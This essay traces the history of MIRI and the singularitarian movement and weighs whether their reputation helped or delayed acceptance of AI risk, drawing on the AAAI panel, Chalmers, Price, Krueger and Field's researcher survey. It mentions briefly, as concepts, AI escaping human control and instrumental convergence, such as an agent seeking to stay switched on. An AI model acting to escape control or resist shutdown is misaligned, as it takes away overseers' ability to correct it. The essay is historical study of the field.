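# Did its singularitarian origins help or delay the acceptance of AI risk?

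## Who first organised around AI risk, and what else did they believe?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence escapes human control, with consequences as severe as human extinction. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American nonprofit, was the first organisation to make it a central concern. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist then aged 20, founded it in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since January 2013.

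The founders set out to build superhuman AI. They looked forward to a technological singularity, a point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee, and hoped it would end poverty, illness and death. The same small circle also warned that it might end humanity, and outsiders heard this warning together with the circle's other beliefs. People who work on AI risk and their critics still disagree about whether those beliefs helped the subject or held it back.

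### The vocabulary

According to *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (Bostrom, 2005), the biologist Julian Huxley was apparently the first to use the word "transhumanism", in 1957, for the belief that the human species can transcend itself. The word now means the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and present intelligence.

Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher prominent in the transhumanist movement, also traced the idea of the singularity. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled talking with his late colleague John von Neumann about technological progress that seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that beat people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual task. The resulting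 "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expected the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly afterwards. He presented this at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre, where he also asked whether people could avoid such progress or at least guide it.

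By the 2000s the word "singularity" had several meanings. Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can date the arrival of AI fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
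| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then be stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind would do, so the future beyond that point is wholly unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Minds that can raise their own intelligence can use the gain to raise it again | The loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

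He argued that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims contradict one another. For example, anyone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power) past the arrival of superhuman AI to forecast the year 2099 contradicts both of the other schools. The differences also matter for AI risk. The institute's warning grew out of the idea of an intelligence explosion and doesn't depend on Kurzweil's timelines or any promise of immortality. The strong event-horizon claim even undercuts the warning, because nobody could predict that a superintelligence will be dangerous if nothing about it can be predicted.

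Few outsiders distinguished the three meanings. Yudkowsky complained that they were mixed into "Singularity paste". He also thought newspaper readers had invented a fourth meaning, that some crazy nerds expect some huge nerd thing to happen and that it is a "geek religion". As early as 2007, then, the institute's founder was describing stigma by association, in which an idea is discredited because of the people and beliefs associated with it.

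The Extropians were a libertarian, strongly optimistic transhumanist group of the late 1980s and 1990s, best known for their mailing list. Yudkowsky was arguing on the list at 17. In a surviving message, *Re: Singularity-worship*, Yudkowsky (1996) defends his idea of "smartness" against a correspondent who doubted that intelligence could keep rising without limit. The subject line suggests that the comparison with religion was familiar to enthusiasts long before journalists took it up.

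Mark Plus, an Extropian, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 for someone who believes in the concept of a singularity. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) narrowed the term to someone who thinks the creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end". On his rough scale, helping when a chance arises counted for 25 per cent, looking for chances for 50, and full planning for 80. *Singularitarianism*, an entry on the website LessWrong by steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala, notes that later writers, such as Kurzweil, used the word without Yudkowsky's principles.

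### An institute to build a mind

The *Principles* appeared on 1 January 2000, the same day as *The Plan to Singularity*, a longer document in which Yudkowsky (2000) proposed the institute. He wanted a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human but can redesign itself, then use the added intelligence to redesign itself again, until it passes human ability. He set 2010 as the target but preferred 2005.

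He was in a hurry because he feared nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules), not AI. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and he expected it to lead to war. He believed a superhuman AI would be powerful enough to prevent the catastrophe if it arrived in time. A nonprofit would pay for the prototype and give sympathisers somewhere to send money.

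Yudkowsky posted *The Plan to Singularity* to the Singularitarian, Extropian and transhuman mailing lists, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. His announcement, preserved in the Extropians' archive, ends with a signature that includes the phrases "Voting for Libertarians" and "Heading for Singularity". He and the Atkinses, two internet entrepreneurs, founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000. It worked mainly over the internet at first and received its donations from transhumanists and futurists, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), an encyclopaedia article that survives on a blog and is not the strongest source.

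The Singularity Institute obtained tax exemption in April 2001. The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, carried the announcement on a page now titled *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. The announcement gave the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose as "to directly implement the Singularity" by building the first transhuman AI. It also mentioned work on "Friendly AI", meaning AI with benevolent goals, and reported that the Singularity Institute was starting to press the idea on other AI projects.

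### From building it to preventing harm from it

Documents show that the institute changed its purpose gradually, though short histories usually date the change to 2005. Yudkowsky had first assumed that a superintelligent mind would also be highly ethical, which would mean that only speed mattered. In his April 2001 revision of the *Principles*, he already described that certainty in the past tense and wrote that Friendly AI had made matters "a bit more complicated". According to Timelines Wiki, he fully recognised sometime between 2000 and 2003 that a superintelligence need not follow human morality.

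Two months after that revision, Yudkowsky (2001) asked in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* whether a transhuman mind would be benevolent or malevolent, and described an architecture for a benevolent one. The paper was both a safety document and a construction plan. The institute still meant to build such a mind, but it had come to see that building it badly could be fatal.

The institute's public presentation changed more slowly than its concerns. In April 2004, *Prospective: The Singularity Institute* (Nova, 2004) copied text from the institute's website, which promised smarter-than-human intelligence "in the next few years or decades" through AI, brain enhancement or direct links between brains and computers. The institute sponsored TransVision, the annual conference of the World Transhumanist Association, that summer and again in 2005, when it was held in Caracas.

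In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. That year its staff spoke about AI and existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, at Stanford University and at a life-extension conference of the Immortality Institute. Yudkowsky wrote chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an academic collection that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited and Oxford University Press published in 2008. Histories single out 2005 because of this activity. However, Timelines Wiki found that the institute did not change the purpose stated on its tax returns, "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", until 2007.

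In September 2007, the reporter Bailey (2007) described the institute's goal without mentioning building AI. His article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, said the institute chiefly wanted to make sure that any smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to people. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a later paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, stated the aim more soberly, as reducing the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion.

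### Hope and warning on the same page

The *Principles* contain both utopian promises and warnings, so a historian cannot divide the founders' writings into early utopian texts and later cautionary ones, then ask which set a given reader had seen. Under the heading "Apotheosis", Yudkowsky held out endless growth in mind and strength for every human being. In the next paragraph he allowed that superintelligences might have no reason to be fond of humanity, so that "we get broken up into spare atoms". He added that the machines might even be right and the humans wrong.

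A few pages later, he considered a "Shiva-Singularity", in which everybody knows beforehand that the new intelligence will exterminate humanity. He thought even this might be a goal that people could share, since dying in the creation of something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age. He ranked it well below utopia, but a hostile reader could use this passage alone to argue that these people did not mind human extinction.

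In the same text, Yudkowsky opposed slowing down. He argued that banning a technology in democracies would leave it to rogue states and terrorists, that a law against nanotechnology would make it easier to pass laws against AI, and that delay would condemn people then alive to die of old age. He wrote that all four of his grandparents were living and that he wanted them to stay alive. The institute, by then called MIRI, has since reversed its position, and in January 2024 it called for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

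The founders must have expected outsiders to find all this alarming or absurd. Much of the *Principles* tries to protect the word "singularitarian" from disreputable associations. Yudkowsky insisted that the singularity was a natural event which people would cause by "pressing a button", and he asked anyone with a religious motive to mention it at most once. He warned that going public would attract "a lot of loonies". He also required singularitarians to share whatever fate they expected for everyone else, because otherwise critics could correctly call them Nazis.

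In the *Plan*, though, Yudkowsky decided against hiding the strange parts. He thought introductory pages might tone them down but advanced ones should not, because opponents would accuse the group of plotting the end of humanity whatever it admitted.

He was very young when he wrote these, and he later filed the *Principles* on his website under "obsolete". Most AI researchers had probably never read these writings, so they are weak evidence of what researchers knew or thought of the institute. They do show that the hope was the motive for founding an institute.

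### The Singularity Summits and LessWrong

Most outsiders came across these ideas through the Singularity Summits, yearly public conferences that the institute ran from 2006 to 2012. The institute and Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program held the first, which was free, on 13 May 2006 in the university's Memorial Auditorium (Singularity Institute press release, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, 2006). The speakers included Kurzweil, Bostrom and Max More, a founder of the Extropian movement. They also included the Stanford roboticist Sebastian Thrun, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, and Bill McKibben, an environmentalist who opposes human enhancement.

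Yudkowsky told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that the outcome could be "very, very good" if people handled it well and equally bad if they made a mistake, giving the danger as much weight as the benefit. But the *Chronicle* also described the first Summit as a "Bay Area coming-out party for the tech-inspired philosophy called transhumanism", and that could easily have been the one thing a reader remembered about the event. The Center for Genetics and Society, which monitors human biotechnology, reproduced the opening of the article.

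The meetings drew sizeable audiences. Abate (2007), in *Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence*, announced that more than 700 scientists and technology leaders would attend the 2007 meeting in San Francisco, while Bailey, who reported on the event itself, put the number at about 600. Rodney Brooks, a leading roboticist at MIT, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research and co-author of the standard AI textbook, both spoke that year. About 500 people came to the 2008 meeting in San Jose, according to TechNewsWorld's *Technological Singularity*, which opened with the jibe that the singularity was the "rapture of the nerds".

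At the 2009 Summit in New York, which drew more than 800 people, the institute's president Michael Vassar told Forbes (2009) that humans in a post-singularity world would be "as powerless as jellyfish". The magazine put this claim about loss of control under a headline about a subculture, titling its picture gallery "The Transhumanists Arrive".

In Scientific American, the science writer Carl Zimmer called the singularity "a peculiar movement" and described how its Summits brought together Kurzweil and other advocates with scientists who worked on robot cars and gene therapy. The Singularity Institute had practical reasons to keep holding the Summit. In its 2011 strategic plan, it described the event as a growing source of funds and valued its record of prestigious speakers, some of whom had gone on to do work relevant to the institute's mission. In December 2012 the institute sold the event,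 together with its name, to Singularity University, a teaching venture co-founded by Kurzweil.

LessWrong, a group blog and forum about clear thinking, brought in a different audience. Yudkowsky launched it in 2009 after writing for several years on Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. His long series of essays there, the Sequences, taught probability, psychology and how to avoid self-deception, often using AI as an example. He wrote them partly to recruit people. According to Timelines Wiki, he had told the institute's supporters as early as 2003 that he planned a book on rationality to attract talent. The readers who gathered around the two blogs became known as the rationalist community. Many of them never called themselves singularitarians, but they learned about AI risk through Yudkowsky, who had defined the term.

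### Two claims, and what to measure them against

Those who think the origins did harm argue that people judge unfamiliar ideas by who holds them. A busy scientist who hears that machines may escape control looks at who is making the argument rather than working through it, and in the 2000s the most visible people making it also talked about living forever and becoming gods. The science journalist John Horgan, in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, introduced Yudkowsky as a smart person who believes preposterous things, and gave as another example a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead.

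Sympathisers saw the problem too. In *The Singularity will go mainstream*, Wood (2008) predicted that people would soon stop dismissing the idea as "freaky or outlandish", and so acknowledged that they still did. On this view, the singularitarian beliefs only did harm, because the case for AI risk doesn't depend on them. Once the subject had a bad name, researchers who took it up risked their own reputations.

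Those who think the origins helped point out that Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, and for thirty-five years nobody founded an organisation to deal with it. To give up a career for the problem in 2000, a person had to believe that superhuman AI was possible, that it might come within decades, and that it mattered more than nearly anything else. Hardly anyone except transhumanists and their friends believed all of that. They argue that without people who held these strange beliefs, there would have been no warning at all, rather than a more reputable one.

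The two claims conflict less than their supporters sometimes suppose, because a movement can start a subject and also make it harder for others to accept. Whether this movement helped or delayed acceptance depends on what would have happened without it, and much of the disagreement comes from leaving that unspecified.

Compared with a world without organised advocates, the institute helped if its writings, meetings and recruits did the subject more good than its reputation did harm. Defenders of the origins usually have this comparison in mind, and it is an easy standard to meet.

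The singularitarian label would have been easier to drop than the beliefs behind it. Yudkowsky could realistically have given his nonprofit a duller name in 2000, but he could hardly have founded it without the hope that drove him to. If the founders had never held those beliefs, there might have been no advocates at all. This complicates the comparison critics tend to make, with a history in which the same people make the same arguments under a neutral name and without talk of apotheosis. Compared with that history, almost any ridicule counts as delay.

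A third possibility is that established scientists, some of whom were already discussing AI risk, would have taken it up on their own. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* describes a Carnegie Mellon University conference around 2000 at which experts debated whether machines smarter than humans would do our bidding or destroy us. In July 2009 the *New York Times* described computer scientists debating limits on research that might lead to loss of human control, according to a passage quoted in Strudelkugel's Slashdot post *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*. If such discussions would have grown into a field anyway, the singularitarians could have delayed acceptance by taking up the subject first and linking it to their other beliefs, but if the discussions would have died out, they deserve credit for persisting.

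### Whose acceptance?

Mainstream acceptance here means that AI researchers, funders and universities, and governments and the public treat AI risk as a legitimate concern. AI researchers do so when they discuss the problem in their own journals and conferences and let students work on it. Funders and universities do so with grants, posts and buildings. Governments and the public do so through laws, official inquiries and ordinary news coverage. These three audiences did not accept AI risk at the same time, and what attracts one can repel another. Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, gave the institute more than $100,000 while it had "Singularity" in its name, but his gift is evidence only of how some Silicon Valley donors saw the institute, not of how computer science professors did.

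The founders thought about audiences from the start. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky wanted to win over internet tycoons and open-source programmers first, then science-fiction fans and readers of *Wired*. His list there does not mention academic AI researchers. He thought the easiest and safest path would involve no interference from politicians and no television programmes about the singularity, though he doubted that governments and the public could be kept unaware.

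## Did researchers dismiss AI risk because of who was warning of it?

The stigma claim is mainly about AI researchers, an audience missing from Yudkowsky's early plan. It describes a vicious circle in which researchers avoid a subject with disreputable advocates, whatever they privately think of the argument, because they expect colleagues to think less of anyone who takes it up. As a result, nobody produces the careful, well-published work that would improve the subject's reputation, and the next researcher has the same reason to avoid it.

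### The reputation trap

The philosopher of science Huw Price calls this a "reputation trap". He described it in a 2015 essay on cold fusion, which he reprinted and updated in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (Price, 2022). Cold fusion is the idea that nuclear reactions like those in the sun can happen near room temperature. Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced evidence for it in 1989, but other laboratories failed to reproduce their results, and most physicists came to regard the field as pseudoscience.

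Price argued that scientists have ignored later work on cold fusion because of circular reasoning. They dismiss new experiments because they "know" cold fusion is pseudoscience, and they know this because attempts to repeat the original experiments failed decades ago. But a failure to replicate is always provisional, so a well-run experiment that reports success should interest people. Few will look at it, because anyone who is open-minded about the subject risks being discredited along with the believers.

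He granted that such traps are useful most of the time. Following Thomas Kuhn, a historian of science, he thought they give a field the stability it needs for ordinary work. He objected to them where wrongly ignoring an idea would do far more harm than wrongly investigating it. With a possible catastrophe, investigating a false alarm wastes some research money, while ignoring a real danger could kill millions of people.

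Price's own example also shows why scientists rely on reputation. In 2015 he was impressed by Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working cold-fusion reactor, and suspected the field would soon be mainstream. Two years later, after Rossi had settled a lawsuit against his financial backers, Price left a demonstration in Stockholm without much confidence in the machine. He still defends the wider field, most recently in *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2025). *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015), a blog post about the original essay, explained the trap by comparing cold fusion to alien abductions and Bigfoot, which hardly anyone thinks scientists should spend more time on.

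Price had AI risk in mind too. In 2012 he was planning the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the astronomer Martin Rees and the programmer Jaan Tallinn. He told Rees that people regarded some of its topics as "a bit flakey", and the founders decided to use Cambridge's reputation to counter that impression. At a workshop the centre held in 2017, researchers who felt they had met this problem in their own work spoke about AI risk, nanotechnology risk, geoengineering and cold fusion. Their testimony shows that people working on AI risk felt the stigma, but finding out why others stayed away requires looking at what those others said.

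### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

The best record of what leading AI researchers thought comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, commissioned a study of the long-term effects of AI. He and Bart Selman of Cornell University chaired a panel of 25 researchers, most of whom met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. This was the debate that the *New York Times* reported that July.

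The organisers knew that the worry came from Good's intelligence explosion and Vinge's singularity, and cited both in the panel's terms of reference, which AAAI still publishes. They asked the panel to respond to concerns about losing control of intelligent machines and to sort the "myths and potential realities" in people's anxieties.

In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the chairs described overall scepticism among the panelists about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. The subgroup on these questions suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The interim report itself barely explains why. It comes closest when it compares AI scientists with the molecular biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss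 the dangers of altering genes. The biologists faced a fast-moving technology, whereas AI scientists openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

The singularity did influence the discussion. The chairs named Kurzweil as the best representative of the utopian view, traced the fear of catastrophe to popular novels and films, and treated both as "radical" perspectives. They also cited Kurzweil's book *The Singularity is Near*, and a forthcoming film of the same name, as a sign of growing urgency among non-experts. They did not mention the Singularity Institute or its argument that a superintelligence might have no reason to care about people. The panel was therefore judging something close to the "Singularity paste" that Yudkowsky had complained of two years earlier, along with ideas from Hollywood films.

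Selman, one of the two chairs, gave more direct evidence about five years later. In the slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion* (Selman), he recalled that the warnings "came from outside AI" and that panelists felt they were too alarmist and perhaps over-hyped. His account confirms that it mattered who was giving the warnings. But he also mentioned their tone, so nobody can tell how much each mattered, and "outside AI" includes novelists and film-makers as well as singularitarians.

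Other facts about the panel fit poorly with a strict reputation trap, which would have kept respectable people away from the subject. The panel was a scientific society's formal inquiry, and the society's president started it. Some panelists wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and study how likely one was, and the panel generally supported more work on verifying how complex systems behave. David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, reportedly thought a singularity could come within a couple of decades. Sebastian Thrun was on the panel even though he had spoken at the first Singularity Summit in 2006. Horvitz later sponsored further work of the same kind, and *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces that study's origins to the panel.

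The panel's members were eminent, though, and could discuss a fringe topic with little risk to their careers, especially when most of them were going to conclude that there was little to fear. A doctoral student choosing a thesis had much more to lose. The panel's reassurance also did not come through well in the press. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists a *New York Times* article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

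### Chalmers on academic neglect

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, asked in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) why academics had paid so little attention to the idea. He observed that few had appreciated Good's article when it appeared, and that most later discussion was on internet forums, in popular books and at workshops of the Singularity Institute. He suggested that "perhaps" the idea's "highly speculative flavor" was responsible. He offered this guess in a single sentence, and he blamed the idea more than the people who held it.

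Chalmers's history supports those who defend AI risk's singularitarian origins against the charge that the institute drove academics away. Chalmers, one of the best-known philosophers in the world, first saw the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997, and the institute's invitation to its 2009 Singularity Summit prompted him to work on the subject.

His remedy was to write the argument out so that a critic would have to say which step was wrong. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

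1. There will be AI before long, which he took to mean within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after that.

It follows that there will be AI++, unless a disaster, a lack of will or a deliberate effort prevents it. He supported the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to copy its workings in detail, and that such a copy would be intelligent. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.

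The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* then published 26 commentaries. In a second article, *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers counted about fifteen that endorsed the idea or discussed it sympathetically, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that rejected it outright. He thought four of those seven had not really engaged with his arguments. Academics were evidently willing to discuss the singularity once a respected colleague raised it in a journal. But the commentators included Kurzweil, Bostrom and a researcher from the Singularity Institute, so the count doesn't measure academic opinion in general, and Chalmers was not a neutral judge of his critics.

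*Motivation (David Chalmers)* (2010), a post by the editors of the scholarly collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, quoted his complaint as their reason for compiling the book. The collection also reprinted the AAAI panel's findings as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012).

### Ridicule in print, politeness in person

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes the danger is serious, collected published dismissals in *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021). Some clearly refer to the idea's singularitarian origins. One passage he quotes addresses people who have "embraced the notion of the technological singularity" and calls their belief a dangerous "fantasy". Other critics wrote of "crypto-religious" concerns and a "nerd Apocalypse". The press used similar language much later. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) cites a July 2023 *Washington Post* article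 that traced the risk to thought experiments "at the fringes of tech culture" and quoted critics who compared the claims to religion.

Yet many of the insults on Yampolskiy's list would be odd descriptions of a singularitarian. Critics also called the people who worried about AI "luddite" and "technophobic", although Yudkowsky had founded his institute to build a superintelligence as fast as he could. Others mentioned the Terminator or Frankenstein. People who disliked the conclusion seem to have used any insult available, including association with the singularity.

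Yampolskiy also sorted the sceptics' arguments, as opposed to their insults, into about 35 types. Thirteen are technical, such as the claim that people could always turn a machine off. Only one, that AI safety researchers don't write code, is plainly about the people giving the warning. This is only weak evidence against the stigma claim, because a scientist who avoids a subject for fear of embarrassment is unlikely to say so in print and may not even know it.

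Personal accounts can reveal attitudes that people don't publish. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who works on AI safety, recalled in a 2026 memoir that his colleagues had mostly stopped mocking him by about 2016. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone, they would call that cool and tell him about their own work on computer vision or another speciality. He felt he was "being treated like I'm in a cult", as though people were politely changing the subject to avoid hearing his strange beliefs.

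Krueger's story shows the social distance but doesn't establish its cause. He didn't connect the awkwardness with the singularity or the institute, and he admitted that he still doesn't really know what was going on. Many strangers wouldn't have known how to reply to the way he introduced himself. He also remembered that many colleagues thought it acceptable to work on AI safety, as speculative research with no clear value. That attitude is milder than the one Price described, in which even looking into a subject ruins a scientist's reputation.

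### Other reasons to ignore the warning

Researchers had at least five other reasons to pay little attention to AI risk, and most would have applied even if nobody had used the word "singularity".

The simplest explanation is that human-level AI seemed very far away. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who had served on the AAAI panel, compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In the 2000s this was a natural view for anyone who built robots. Selman noted that Stanley, a self-driving car of 2005, had driven around "blind" because machines could not yet interpret camera images. By the time of his talk, he believed, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds about how urgent the risk was. The main reason he gave was that machines were starting to see and hear, and he did not mention better spokesmen or a better name. His account is the strongest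 evidence that the apparent distance of human-level AI mattered more than stigma, since he had chaired the sceptical panel and had no obvious reason to favour either side.

AI researchers had also heard extravagant promises before. Funders lost faith in the field in the mid-1970s and again in the early 1990s, periods known as "AI winters", after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023), a doctoral thesis, draws on interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly conducted between 2017 and 2019. The specialists worried that hype leads people to expect or fear more than researchers can deliver, though many admitted exaggerating a little themselves to win funding. Galanos also found that prominent people without technical training had dominated public debate about utopias and doom.

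Distrust based on failed forecasts is hard to separate from stigma. A scientist who had lived through an AI winter could distrust the dates Kurzweil predicted because similar forecasts had failed, which is a judgement about evidence. But it was stigma by association if she then ignored Yudkowsky because he also talked about the singularity, without noticing that his argument didn't depend on predicting dates.

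The quality of the arguments was another reason for dismissal. Chalmers, who sympathised, said that earlier discussion had often been "non-rigorous". The charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky examined the institute's case in detail in 2012 and was unpersuaded. Much of the case was on websites and blogs, where a researcher used to proofs and experiments could find little to check. The stigma claim could also explain this, because a subject that careful people avoid will be short of careful work. But stigma had not forced the institute to write mainly for supporters and the general public, as it had chosen to do.

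Researchers also had a stake in their field. Yampolskiy compares them to tobacco companies that denied the dangers of smoking, which is harsh because most of them weren't selling anything. But he also reports that some senior researchers raised concerns about a paper on deliberately malevolent AI because it might harm the development and funding of AI research. Krueger thought something similar happened in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, which had started to succeed around 2012 after long neglect. Asking whether that success was dangerous would have spoiled it for the field's leaders. Self-interest can't explain why philosophers, who had no funding at risk, also neglected the subject.

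Finally, many researchers may never have met the arguments. The best evidence is a survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. He asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying switched on, whatever their final aims. It is central to most arguments that AI could escape control. Only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. (The survey's abstract wrongly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it.) Even fewer, 8 per cent, had a good knowledge of "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a machine should do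 what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

Respondents who knew these ideas worried more. For example, 41 per cent of those less familiar with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than people, agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 15 per cent of those who knew the idea well. Field concluded that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

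His data support this only weakly. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, which means that it accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Cause could also run the other way, since people who worry about a danger read about it. And roughly ten of the respondents were professional AI safety researchers, most of them recruited through the fellowship that paid for the survey. Their answers differed sharply from everyone else's, as the average scores show on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

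| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry | All who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI (here, AI better at science than the best scientists) is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 42% |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 | 43% |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 35% |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 77% |

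A small group that both knows the vocabulary and fears the danger can produce much of such a correlation by itself.

Nine in ten of the people Field contacted didn't reply, and sceptics had less reason than others to do so. Thomas Dietterich, another member of the AAAI panel, declined to take part in a different survey of AI researchers because he thought many of its questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Field's respondents answered in the 2020s, after AI risk had become front-page news. If so many of them still didn't know the basic ideas, ignorance was probably at least as common in 2005, but the survey doesn't show whether researchers then had never come across the subject or had deliberately ignored it.

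One of Field's respondents did make the old association. Asked what was wrong with the passage they had read, this person said it smelled of the same thinking "that Kurzweil used in his books", and explained that nobody can work out the date of human-level intelligence from the number of transistors on a chip. The respondent was using Kurzweil's name as shorthand for a mistake they thought the author had repeated.

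### Stuart Russell's reception

If researchers were ignoring AI risk mainly because of who was warning of it, they should have listened when someone with impeccable credentials gave the same warning. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who had written the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig, began warning about loss of control in 2013, on a panel at a major AI conference. In April 2014 he published an article on the risk with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark.

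Some colleagues did listen. Selman had found the outside warnings alarmist, but his slides recommend building safeguards into AI systems and call this "Friendly AI by design", with Russell's name beside it. "Friendly AI" was the Singularity Institute's phrase from 2001, so Selman was using the outsiders' term while crediting an insider.

Krueger had expected Russell's advocacy to be a turning point, but he saw much less effect in machine learning. His colleagues wrote Russell off as a "GOFAI" researcher, short for "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that came before machine learning began to rise in the 1990s. Krueger also recalled that AI researchers often dismissed *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, as "philosophy".

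If his memory is right, these researchers weren't won over even when the warning came from someone who wasn't a singularitarian. They still judged it partly by its source, but their objection was that the source came from outside machine learning, which could apply to a textbook author as much as to a blogger. A more respectable founder in 2000 would therefore have helped less with this group than critics of the origins suppose. The group gave the most weight to the opinions of the pioneers of deep learning. The three most famous, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, all played down the danger at the time, though Hinton and Bengio later changed their minds.

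Russell's description of his audiences also suggests that researchers were responding to the argument rather than to the people making it. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, he says that technical listeners respond to the problem with "But, but, but...". Some deny that it is real, some say that other things matter more, and some propose an instant solution. He thought many of these replies were poor.

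In a small experiment within his survey, Field gave each respondent one of four readings: an extract by Russell, an older warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a dramatic near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Respondents found Russell's extract the most convincing, but their views on AI risk barely changed whichever text they read, and the differences were too small to be statistically significant. Only 87 people got past this stage of the survey, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The result is consistent with Krueger's memory that a good messenger gets a warmer reception without changing many minds.

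Someone who believes the stigma claim can answer that Russell came too late, because the subject already had a bad name by 2013. On Price's account, anyone who takes up such a subject is tainted by it, which would explain why even Russell failed to persuade. But then his own standing should have suffered, and outside machine learning it plainly didn't. The BBC chose him to give its Reith Lectures in 2021. Price cites this as evidence that it was wrong to treat the worriers as fringe figures, as he thought *Nature*'s editors had done in 2023 when they dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about extinction. Those editors suspected that talk of all-powerful machines helped technology companies attract investment and avoid regulation, which is very different from the older complaint that the worriers were cranks with a quasi-religious belief.

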